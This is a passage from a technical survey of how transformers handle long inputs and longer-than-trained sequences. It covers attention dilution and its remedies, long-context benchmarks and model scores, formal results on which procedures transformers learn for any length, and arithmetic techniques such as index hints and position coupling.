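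Gollapudi and colleagues also tested Gemini-3-flash, a Google model they had not trained for the task. Its score fell from 95.0 to 16.2, which they take as a sign that the collapse is not specific to their model. The drop is weak evidence for dilution, because the dense retriever's score fell almost as far on the same documents.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy makes the scores sharper as the input grows. Scalable softmax multiplies every score by $s \log n$, where $s$ is a tuned or learned constant. The target's weight becomes

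$$w = \frac{n^{sD}}{n^{sD} + n - 1} \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1-sD}}$$

and no longer shrinks with $n$ as long as $sD$ is above 1. Gollapudi and colleagues started $s$ at 0.43, which requires a lead of at least 2.3. At a million tokens, a lead of 3 then gives the target 0.98 of the weight and a lead of 2 gives it 0.13. YaRN's score multiplier works on the same principle, with a constant set by the extension factor.

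Scaling magnifies every difference between scores, so a distractor that outscores the target gets even more of the weight, and a head that should spread its weight across many moderately relevant tokens narrows to a few. In the search task with 10,000 documents, scaling raised the right document's attention weight only from 0.0018 to 0.019, but that was enough to raise the success rate from almost zero to 16.5%.

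Sparse attention instead reduces the number of tokens that compete. In the search model, layer 16 ranks the documents by their raw attention scores, and from layer 17 on the query attends only to the top 256. Training also used 256 documents, so the later layers work with the same number as they did in training. However, they cannot use any document that layer 16 ranked too low. This matters little when one document holds the answer, but a question about a whole collection of 10,000 documents would be answered from only 256 of them.

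*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with α-entmax, a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. In the simplest version, with α = 2, a token with score $z_i$ gets the weight $\max(z_i - \tau, 0)$, where the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights sum to one. A token whose score is at least one point higher than every other token's therefore gets all the weight, however many other tokens there are. However, a token with zero weight gets no training signal through that head's scores, so the head cannot learn from that example that it should have attended to that token.

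Combining scaling with a shortlist slows the decline but does not stop it. On LIMIT, a test in which the model finds short biographies by matching words, the transformer with both was right 50.1% of the time with 46 biographies and 13.5% with 10,000. The dense retriever was right 2.9% of the time on the larger set, but the transformer needs roughly a thousand times as much memory as the retriever's index.

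### The middle of the input

Trained models attend to some positions more than others, which the dilution formula does not account for. Tang and colleagues describe a U-shaped bias, in which models attend less to the middle of the input than to its ends and so more often miss evidence in the middle. Two features of the architecture probably contribute. Rotary encoding tends to favour nearby tokens, which helps material close to a question at the end of the input. The mask lets every later token draw on the first ones, so information from the opening spreads into many other vectors through the layers. Material in the middle benefits less from either effect.

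### Finding one fact and combining many

If $k$ tokens are all relevant and all score $D$ above the rest, each gets

$$w = \frac{e^D}{k\,e^D + n - k}$$

which is never more than $1/k$. The head returns their average. When the relevant tokens carry the same value, that average is nearly the same for ten of them as for a hundred, so a head that easily detects whether something occurs does not directly show how often. Errors also add up over many facts, as they do over the carries in a long sum.

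Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, tried to separate these demands from length itself. They assembled 6,550 questions on natural texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and marked the passages that each answer depends on. With $L$ for the length of the text, $S$ for the number of evidence tokens and $H$ for the distance from the start of the first passage to the end of the last, they define

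$$\text{scope} = \frac{S}{L}, \qquad \text{dispersion} = \frac{H - S}{L - S}$$

Dispersion is 0 when all the evidence is in one block and 1 when it spans the whole text. A third measure, depth, is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the one before. Comparing the release years of two films has depth two, because both years can be looked up independently before the comparison.

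Four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered the questions. Within a task, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile went with a drop of 2.1 points for scope, 1.6 for depth, 1.1 for dispersion and 1.7 for length. The same increase in length went with a drop of 2.0 points when the evidence was widely scattered and 1.1 when it was not. Qin and colleagues call the first of these declines sharp, which seems too strong for a difference of 0.9 points. Scope and dispersion together went with a larger difference, with models scoring 6.5 points higher on questions low on both than on questions high on both. These results are correlations, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash a larger scope went with slightly higher scores.

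Length alone may do little harm if the extra text is easy to ignore. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a small pilot put up to 63,000 tokens of prose without any digits before arithmetic problems. The failure rate of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, stayed within four points. Prose without digits is unlikely to compete with the numbers in a problem, so the lead $D$ was probably large. The inputs also fit within the model's 131,072-token window, so the pilot did not test extrapolation. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which longer inputs hurt performance by themselves.

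### How the tests work and what models score

The oldest kind of long-input test hides one sentence, the needle, in unrelated text and asks about it. RULER extends this to 13 synthetic tasks, including finding several needles, following a chain of variable assignments, picking out the most frequent words and answering questions. Qin and colleagues report that when RULER came out in 2024, most models could effectively use no more than half their advertised window. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated for the best models, so it is now much less useful for telling them apart.

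A needle that repeats the question's words is easy to match. *NoLiMa* (2025) removes most of this overlap. Its needle might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, while the question asks who has been to Dresden. In the formula, the target's lead then comes from an association instead of a shared word and is probably smaller. *SCOUT* (2026) points to a similar contrast in other tests, where scores are near perfect on standard needles but fall sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the key information is implicit.

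OpenAI's MRCR test measures whether a model can tell similar needles apart. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), it scatters several requests in the same format, with their replies, through a long conversation and asks for one of the replies by number. For example, a model might have to reproduce the fifth of eight poems about the sea. All eight match the topic, so the model must also keep track of their order.

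Scores on this test have risen quickly. In May 2026, *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 26 models at lengths from 8K to a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85.0 on the eight-needle version over lengths up to 128K, but 49.7 over lengths up to a million. GPT-5.2 fell from 88.2 to 47.3, though part of that drop may be because Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's window. By September, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the new model scored 100.0% between 256K and 512K tokens and 96.3% between 512K and a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 91.5% and 73.8% over the same ranges. Because the eight needles are scattered through the input, the perfect score means the model was no weaker in the middle, at least on this task.

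Smaller models have not kept up. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports 41.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the budget model of the same generation as Sol, and 91.5% for Sol.

Models still fall short of perfect scores on tests that require combining items. GraphWalks fills the prompt with the links of a network. One version asks which nodes link directly to a given node, and another asks for a search outwards over several steps. At a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the first version and 79.4 on the second, according to Agentpedia, which relays figures from Anthropic's system card. Both versions draw on links scattered through the whole input, so the 18-point difference comes mainly from the need to take steps that depend on earlier ones. At 256K tokens, the model scored 91.1 on the multi-step version. These figures date from mid-2026, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

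OOLONG-synth tests aggregation by joining many short classification items into one document and asking a question about all of them, such as how many belong to a given class. In October 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management* described it as not yet saturated. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), aggregation was the first ability to decline as inputs grew. Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93.1% to 60.7% on aggregation questions between 32K and 200K tokens, but still scored 81.7% on a measure of how well its answers kept to the documents.

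Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found retrieval and question answering the most fragile abilities. Their retrieval test was MRCR, which requires models to distinguish between eight near-identical items, and this partly explains the difference between the two findings. Strong models can also do worse when tasks get harder but not longer. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on synthetic tasks of 128K tokens, but the performance of all of them dropped steeply when the tasks became harder.

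### Windows that come from training on long texts

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3 all accept up to a million tokens. Context windows this long mostly come from further training on long texts, so a good score within the window shows how well a model handles lengths it was probably trained on. The score is evidence of extrapolation only if the developer has published the training lengths and the test exceeds them.

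Developers commonly train a model first on inputs of 4K to 32K tokens and extend it later with further training on longer ones, because the number of token pairs in attention grows with the square of the input length. An input of a million tokens is 32 times as long as one of 32K and needs about 1,000 times as many comparisons. Tang and colleagues add that long training texts are scarce and that the further training often makes a model worse on short inputs. They also note that many open-weight models reach their longest inputs by rescaling RoPE without further training, so testing them at those lengths does measure extrapolation.

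The search experiment also tested MSA-4B, a model about seven times larger that had trained on much longer inputs. It was no better than the unmodified 600-million-parameter model up to 2,500 documents, but at 10,000 it answered 16.0% of queries correctly, compared with 0.2% for the smaller model. Training on longer inputs seems to prevent the collapse, though MSA-4B's larger size may also have helped. MSA-4B still did worse than the dense retriever, despite near-perfect scores on RULER's needle tasks.

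### Sparse, linear and recurrent alternatives

Linear attention avoids the quadratic cost by dropping the exponential. A function $\phi$ transforms queries and keys, and the output becomes

$$\text{output}_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)\, v_j^\top}{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)}$$

Neither sum depends on the query, so the model can update both as it reads and discard the individual tokens. Its memory stays the same size however long the input gets, but stored items interfere with one another. If $\phi(k)$ has 128 entries, at most 128 keys can be fully independent of one another, and any further key overlaps with some already stored. State-space models such as Mamba are also recurrent, carrying a fixed-size state from token to token with learned rules for what to keep.

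These models can run on inputs of any length with a constant amount of computation per token, but that does not make them accurate on long inputs. After a million tokens, the state may hold values that never occurred in training, much like a rotary angle outside its trained range. There is little evidence on this point. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) surveys 21 attention methods and related systems and finds only limited evidence that Mamba can retrieve precise details. It lists length generalisation as a direction for future work.

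Sparse attention has better direct support. The search model with a shortlist stayed close to the dense retriever's performance when searching about 40 times as many documents as it had trained on. Huo and Li's models, which use this kind of sparse attention in most layers, also worked on inputs far longer than those in training. Both results come from small models on retrieval tasks.

Some large models, such as Kimi K3, now combine linear attention layers with ordinary softmax ones. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* credits this design for Kimi K3's strong results on long web-search tasks. Those results show that the mixture is useful on long tasks, but not that it works beyond its training length. Tang and colleagues' position repair also worked on Jet-Nemotron, another mixed model. Its softmax layers still use positions and still divide their weight among all the tokens they attend to.

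## Which procedures transformers can learn for inputs of any length

Position encodings and attention affect every task, but they do not explain why a transformer trained in the same way works on longer inputs for one task and fails for another. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch to count from one number to another. A model trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of 100. Models trained on parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s, did no better than chance on strings five bits longer than those in training.

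### What a transformer can represent and what training finds

A transformer can represent a procedure if some setting of its weights carries it out. Proofs that such a setting exists usually construct the weights by hand. Without a position encoding, the same weights can be applied to inputs of any length, so a correct setting could work on a million tokens as well as on ten. But training covers only short inputs, on which many wrong settings give the same answers as the correct one. For example, there are weights that compute parity, but training on short strings does not find them.

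Some representations also have to change with length. Halving a token's position is easy in Python, but Zhou and colleagues argue that position vectors learned for halving positions up to 20 would probably not work at position 50, because no natural set of vectors supports this arithmetic at every length.

### The RASP-L conjecture

RASP is a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. Each line either applies a function to every token separately, as a feed-forward network does, or selects earlier tokens for each token by some rule and averages their values, as attention does. The language has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhou and colleagues restricted it to create RASP-L, which is meant to include only programs that a transformer can learn through training. RASP-L variables are small whole numbers. Programs can compare two positions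 or move to a neighbouring one, but can't do any other arithmetic on positions.

The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy will probably generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must express the solution, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits only those data. The conjecture rests on the idea that training tends to find the shortest program that fits. Variety made a large difference in the counting task, where models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all.

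Zhou and colleagues wrote short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a string with no repeated symbols. Models generalised to longer inputs on all four tasks. Zhou and colleagues found no simple program for parity, ordinary addition or copying with repeated symbols, and models failed on all three. The conjecture also explains why writing out intermediate steps made models worse at finding the most frequent symbol, since no short program produces those steps.

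Failing to find a RASP-L program does not prove that none exists, and RASP-L lacks the full formal definition needed for such a proof. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program can exist and still be hard to learn, because a large transformer starts from random weights that mix many computations together.

### Programs that count

C-RASP, a related language with a full definition, allows such proofs. At each position, a program can count the earlier positions where some condition holds, add or subtract counts, and compare them. This program tests whether a string $x$ has more a's than b's:

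$$A(i) = \#\{j \le i : x_j = \text{a}\}, \qquad B(i) = \#\{j \le i : x_j = \text{b}\}, \qquad M(i) = \big[B(i) + 1 \le A(i)\big]$$

The answer is the value of $M$ at the last position. For abaab, the values of $A$ are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and those of $B$ are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, so the answer is true.

A transformer can do the same with one head that spreads its attention evenly and assigns the value 1 to each a and −1 to each b. The head's output is $(A-B)/n$, where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of a's and b's and $n$ is the length, so it is positive exactly when a's are in the majority. The same weights work at every length as long as the arithmetic is precise enough to distinguish small outputs from zero. With one extra a in about a million symbols, the output is about 0.000001.

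Programs can also nest counts. A string of brackets is balanced if closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. To check this, a program compares the two counts at every position and then counts the positions where the comparison fails. An extended version of C-RASP can also refer to tokens a fixed distance away and to patterns of positions that repeat with a fixed period.

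### A guarantee for an idealised learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proves that an idealised learner generalises on every task with a C-RASP program. For each $n$, the learner considers all transformers with a window of $n$ tokens that give the right answer on every input up to length $n/2$. It then picks one whose complexity score is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible. The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also includes a penalty on attention that depends only on position:

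$$\sum_{\text{layers, heads}} \; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big| p_1^\top K^\top Q\, p_j \big|^2$$

Here $p_j$ is the vector for position $j$, and $K$ and $Q$ are the matrices that produce keys and queries. The penalty discourages accidental attention between positions too far apart to have occurred together in training.

The theorem relies on the idea of a limit transformer, which has an unlimited window but can use positions only through repeating patterns and fixed distances. If one limit transformer solves a task at every length, then for every large enough $n$, the learner's choice after training on inputs up to length $n/2$ is correct on all inputs up to length $n$. The proof shows that bounding the complexity score leaves only finitely many procedures, and that each wrong one makes its first mistake at some finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all of these mistakes,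 only correct procedures remain. Any C-RASP program can be turned into a limit transformer, so the guarantee covers all of them.

The same paper compares these predictions with the results of ordinary training on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Models were trained on lengths up to 50 and tested on lengths up to 150. They generalised on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the four that provably have none. The algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern, with majority and copying without repeats among the successes. The researchers chose the training settings using results up to length 100, so only the results for lengths 101 to 150 are independent of that choice.

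One of the languages transformers fail on looks very easy: a string belongs to it if the last symbol other than e is b. A recurrent network only has to store the most recent symbol that isn't e, and recurrent networks do well on all 17 languages. A transformer has to find that symbol however many e's follow it, and it can't do this by counting or by looking back a fixed distance.

### Why parity and repeated copying fail

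The obvious way to compute parity is to go through the bits and switch between "even" and "odd" at each 1. This takes as many steps as there are bits, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) runs the same layers more times on longer inputs, so the number of steps grows with the input.

The alternative is to count all the 1s and check whether the total is even. C-RASP can only compare sums of counts, so it needs a separate clause for each even total, and a finite program cannot have enough clauses for inputs of every length. Transformers have a similar problem. A head that attends equally to every bit outputs the fraction of 1s. For 50 bits, this fraction can take 51 values, which alternate between even and odd totals. For 100 bits, 101 values alternate within the same range. Learning the alternations for 50 bits would not by itself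 make a feed-forward network produce the extra alternations.

A transformer can easily copy a string in which no symbol repeats. It finds the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and writes the symbol that followed it. An attention head that does this is called an induction head. In the string abaab, however, a is followed once by a and twice by b, so the last symbol written does not determine the next one. The model must therefore track how much of the string it has copied, which means looking back a distance that grows with the string's length.

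The proof that copying is impossible for a limit transformer splits the input in half. Because positions have a restricted role, information from the first half can reach the second only as totals over a fixed number of groups of tokens. For an input of length $2N$, this information fits into $c \log N$ bits, where $c$ depends on the transformer. But copying a random string of $N$ bits requires all $N$ bits, which is more than $c \log N$ once $N is large enough. The same argument shows that a limit transformer cannot add numbers of every length in the ordinary format, although a different input format can change the task so that the argument no longer applies.

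### Which finite-state tasks are learnable

C-RASP programs can be hard to find, even for simple tasks. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, give an efficient algorithm that decides whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program.

Two of their examples look nearly the same, but only the first has a C-RASP program. The first language consists of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and the second of strings built from ab and aabb. The height at any point in a string is the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. In the first language, each bbaa block drops below zero once and reaches −2 exactly once, so a program can check that these two counts match. In the second, an aabb block reaches height 2 once and an ab block never does, but the total counts do not show whether the current block has already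 reached height 2. For example, the valid string abaabbaabb and the invalid string ababaababb both leave height zero three times and reach height 2 twice.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers on 125 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths for languages with a C-RASP program and dropped sharply soon after length 50 for the others.

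### How long the training strings must be

The guarantee holds from some training length onwards, but the theorem does not give that length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) derived bounds on it for C-RASP programs with one layer and for a restricted class with two. In 2026, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP in general, even with two layers.

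A bound would have to give, for programs up to a certain size, a length within which any two that behave differently disagree on some string. If this length were computable, a computer could decide whether two programs are equivalent by testing all strings up to that length. It could then decide whether a program ever accepts a string by comparing it with one that accepts nothing. But for any system of whole-number equations, including those with multiplication, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equations have a solution. To encode $2 \times 3$, for example, the string has two x's followed by three blocks, each containing two z's and one y, along with marker symbols that keep the blocks equal in size. Counting the z's gives 6. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it has a solution, so no computable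 bound exists.

The result is about the worst case. Any two different programs still give different outputs on some input of finite length, and for a simple task that length can be short. For one-layer programs that test for a majority, the required length grows only with the square of the largest constant in the program.

A transformer that also rounds numbers to a fixed precision inside attention can count only up to a threshold, which makes it possible to bound the required length. Such transformers correspond to C-RASP₊, a fragment of C-RASP in which no count is subtracted from another. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the required length is then at most exponential in the size of the program, and that some programs need exponential length. For example, a program that accepts only a string of exactly $n$ a's can store $n$ in about $\log_2 n$ bits, so 20 bits are enough to specify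 a string of a million symbols. However, C-RASP₊ cannot express the majority test, on which transformers generalise well.

An exponential length bound allows a doubly exponential number of strings, but Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, reduce the number of examples needed to a single exponential. They write repeated parts of a string in short form, so that a thousand a's become "a, 1,000 times". If two C-RASP₊ programs differ, they disagree on some string whose short form has polynomial length. To prove this, the researchers turn the programs into machines with counters, remove the loops from a successful run and put back a small selection of them, each repeated as often as necessary. The bound also covers one-layer C-RASP.

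This may explain an apparent counterexample. If the number of a's cannot exceed $2k$, a C-RASP program can test parity by listing the even totals 0, 2, 4 and so on up to $2k$. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalise, but they fail even at moderate values such as $k = 50$. The list has $k+1$ entries, so the new bound on the number of training examples is exponential in $k$. Testing for more than $k$ a's requires storing only the number $k$, which keeps the bound polynomial, and transformers do generalise on that task. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because an upper bound does not show that training needs that many examples.

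### A few long strings or many short ones

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider the number of training strings and their length together. They study fixed-precision transformers without position encodings. As such a transformer reads a string, it can never return to a state it has left. A machine that combines the trained model with the correct one can track where they disagree, and its longest chain of states has at most $C$ steps. A string too short to reach the end of the chain may not reveal a disagreement.

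With $N$ random training strings of up to $K$ symbols from an alphabet of size $s$, their bound on the error at any longer length has the form

$$\text{error} \le \frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\, a_C(K)}, \qquad a_C(K) = \Pr\big[\text{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\big]$$

$B$ depends on the sizes of the transformers and the required confidence. Each random symbol advances the machine with probability at least $1/s$, so $a_C(K)$ is a lower limit on the chance that the machine reaches the end within $K$ symbols. With two symbols and $C = 10$, this limit is 1/1,024 for $K = 10$ and 0.59 for $K = 20$. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of strings the bound requires by a factor of about 600. Beyond $K = 20$, longer strings help little, and extra examples matter more.

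Henry and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary training on three kinds of task, including checking whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have occurred. They tested at five times the training length and kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly. Tasks that need a larger transformer required more and longer training examples, but the size of the trained model made little difference. The bound is useful for comparing strategies, but its constants are too large for estimating how much data a given model needs.

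### Where ordinary training departs from the theory

The idealised learner in *A Formal Framework* receives every string up to a given length. There are about $10^{15}$ strings of 50 bits, but Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained on about 8,000 strings per language. The proof also assumes that attention scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the input length, as in scalable softmax. Ordinary transformers lack this scaling, so they can fail on tasks the theorem covers. The theorem does not cover rotary encoding.

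The idealised learner also does not account for what happens during training, such as the overfitting to length that Vasylenko and colleagues found. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues note that generalisation in experiments is always partial. Models may generalise from length 40 to length 500, but their accuracy eventually falls as inputs get longer, even when the transformer is large enough to represent the exact solution.

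The experiments support the predicted failures better than the predicted successes. For each language, Yang, Veseli and colleagues tried 54 combinations of model size and learning rate. Among those that fitted the training lengths perfectly, they chose the one that did best on the longest strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starting points to obtain five perfect runs and plotted the best. If transformers still fail on a language after this search, it is probably hard for them to learn. A success shows that training can find the procedure, but a user who trains one model may well not get it. The mathematics supports the predicted successes better, because it guarantees success for tasks in the class but does not rule out a lucky success on other tasks at twice the training length.

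### Whether pretraining removes the limits

These experiments used small transformers trained on a single task. Pretraining on large amounts of text might teach a model procedures that a small one would never learn. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to copy strings of up to 50 symbols, or find the symbol just before or after a given one.

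Pretraining changed which tasks were easy. Pretrained models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, although the theory predicts failure on longer strings. They had difficulty finding the symbol after the first occurrence of a repeated one, even though a C-RASP program exists for that task. All models were also better at finding the symbol to the right of a given symbol than the one to its left, which the theory does not explain. This may be because natural text gives models much more practice at continuing a sequence than at reversing it.

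These models saw sequences far longer than fifty symbols in pretraining, so the results on short strings do not contradict the theory. The models then had to copy random Lorem Ipsum-style text, about 500 tokens at a time. Errors almost always began at a token that was followed by several different tokens elsewhere in the passage, where an induction head has no unique answer. This suggests that large models rely partly on the same mechanism as small ones, although it still does not test extrapolation.

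In a more direct test, Veitsman and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 further on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. Its accuracy stayed perfect on every task with a C-RASP program and fell on every task without one, while the difference between left and right largely disappeared. Pretraining had therefore not removed the limits in this model. However, GPT-2 is old and small, and no comparable test covers the strongest models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra copies almost perfectly on MRCR, but OpenAI probably trained it at those lengths, so the result doesn't show whether it has the same limits.

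### Models that write intermediate steps

A chain of thought removes the limit on the number of steps, since each token the model writes allows another pass through the layers. In principle, a transformer that writes enough steps can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Without written steps, transformers can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size whose gates can count. Researchers believe that some simple-looking problems are outside TC⁰, such as tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements.

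Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) show in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that this extra power disappears if the model must also generalise to longer chains. They prove that a problem is in TC⁰ if a C-RASP program with a fixed set of symbols can write the chain that solves it. On problems outside TC⁰, the idealised learner therefore fails at some length beyond those it was trained on, however long the training inputs are.

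The obstacles are again copying strings with repeated symbols and finding the latest occurrence of an item. To simulate a Turing machine, a model must find the right tape cell in its notes and read the value written there last. Kraus and colleagues give every cell its own name, called a signpost token, so that the model can find it. They also record each change together with the old value. If a cell starts at 0 and the notes contain the changes 0 to 1, 1 to 0 and 0 to 1, the cell has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now hold 1. The model can work this out by comparing counts, without knowing which change came last.

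Longer tapes need more signposts, so the proof requires an unlimited supply of symbols. The proof uses C\*-RASP, an extension of C-RASP from *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), in which a program can check whether two symbols match without learning each one separately. With this extension, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, and the chain's length grows only in proportion to the machine's running time and the input's length.

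Kraus and colleagues also trained models with 25 million parameters on lengths up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. For parity, an ordinary chain of thought failed beyond the trained lengths. A better chain alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101 it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. Models trained on this format generalised to twice the training length. For tracking five objects, signposts extended success to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved it further. These results come from the three best random seeds, chosen using data that included longer inputs.

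The same ideas helped existing language models without further training. Llama 3.3 70B and two smaller models were better at giving a variable's final value in a program when comments recorded its old and new values at each assignment. Using numbers as signposts generally made the models more accurate at tracking objects and evaluating logical formulas, especially on longer problems. A real model needs only a finite number of signposts, $N/2$ for a window of $N$ tokens if every symbol has its own, but it must have seen each of them in training.

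## Changes that extend string manipulation and arithmetic to longer inputs

*Universal Transformers* (2018) compared several networks trained on strings of 40 digits and tested on strings of 400. The ordinary transformer copied 3% of the long strings correctly, reversed 6% and got no additions right. The Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, copied 35% correctly, reversed 46% and got 2% of additions right. When copying, it got 91% of individual characters right. If its errors had been independent, practically every string of 400 would have contained at least one, so they must have been concentrated in some of the strings.

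Later studies found the problem to be general. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* recounts that Delétang and colleagues (2022) grouped tasks by the kind of memory they require. Transformers failed on longer inputs for every task that needs more than a fixed number of states, and only networks with an added stack or tape solved some of the harder ones. Anil and colleagues (2022) trained models on parity that did equally well within the trained lengths. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the accuracy of these models differed markedly on longer inputs, though all did poorly.

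Pretraining on text only partly helps models handle longer inputs. *Attend or Perish* (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model of about a billion parameters on short problems. Its accuracy at reversing strings fell from 96% on strings of up to 10 characters to 54% on longer ones. On addition, it fell from 97% for numbers of up to four digits to 1.6% for numbers of five to ten digits. When the model reversed a long string incorrectly, it put about half as much attention on the characters it needed as when it reversed one correctly.

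### Reversed digits and index hints

When numbers are written backwards, a model does not have to work out carries in advance, because each answer digit depends only on two input digits and the carry from the previous column. But reversal alone is not enough, as the Llama model in *Attend or Perish* used reversed digits and still had trouble with longer inputs.

The model also has to find the right two digits to add. When Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained models on numbers of up to 10 digits and tested them on 11, they often summed digits next to the correct ones instead. Index hints, which Zhou, Bradley and colleagues introduced in 2023, put a letter before each digit, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. To find the digits for column b, the model only has to look for earlier b's, which an induction head can do at any length.

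Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined reversed digits and index hints with a position encoding called FIRE. It adds a learned bias to the attention score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$:

$$b(i,j) = f\!\left(\frac{\log(c\,(i-j)+1)}{\log(c\,\max(L,i)+1)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is a small neural network, and $c$ and $L$ are learned numbers. The fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is. During training, tokens also received random increasing position numbers from a range larger than the tests required.

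The best of ten models trained on numbers of up to 40 digits got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. The length of the numbers that models could add grew faster than the training length. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not generalise to longer numbers, while those trained on up to 20 digits generalised to 25 digits and those trained on up to 30 generalised to 45. Without index hints, every position encoding tested failed beyond the trained lengths, and one of them, FIRE, did poorly even at 40 digits.

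Index hints double the length of the input, and the model has to write the correct letters as well as the correct digits.

### Scratchpads

A scratchpad breaks a calculation into steps that the model writes down in a fixed format. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) used one for multiplication in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. For 2719 × 1349, the model writes the partial products 24,471, 108,760, 815,700 and 2,719,000. Along the way it writes the running totals 133,231 and 948,931, and then the answer, 3,667,931. All these numbers appear with their digits reversed.

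Each step is much easier than the whole multiplication, but larger numbers require more steps than the model saw in training. Models trained on numbers of up to five digits often left out steps when the numbers were larger, and most of their wrong answers were too short. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* reports that in earlier work, models trained with written steps also failed to generalise to longer numbers, even on simple addition.

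### Labels for each digit's place

Position labels can align the digits without adding any tokens. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, give the same label to digits in the same column. They pad the numbers with zeros to equal length and reverse only the answer, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 049 = 2070:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
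| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled label | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

After the equals sign, which has label 9, the model must produce the digit for label 8. The digits with that label are 3 and 9, which add up to 12, so it writes 2. For label 7, it adds 5, 4 and the carry from 3 + 9 to get 10, and writes 0.

For label 6, the model adds 6 and 0 and must work out whether label 7 produced a carry. The digits at label 7, 5 and 4, add up to nine, so that column produces a carry only if it received one. Its answer digit is 0, so the column must have come to ten. The model adds the carry at label 6 and writes 7. Nothing carries into label 5, where the model writes the padding zero. The answer, read backwards, is 0702.

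Each answer digit therefore depends only on tokens in its own column and the one before, even when a carry runs through a long row of nines. Cho and colleagues found that, in a trained one-layer model, one attention head attended to the two digits to be added and the other to the three tokens that determine the carry. They also proved that one layer with two heads is enough to add very long numbers. By their formula, vectors of 57 entries suffice for numbers of about a million digits.

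In training, the labels start from a random number so that the model sees every label up to a chosen maximum. It cannot use labels above that maximum. After training on up to 30 digits, the median model over eight runs got more than 95% of 200-digit sums right. The paper's own version of index hints failed completely at 70 digits and above.

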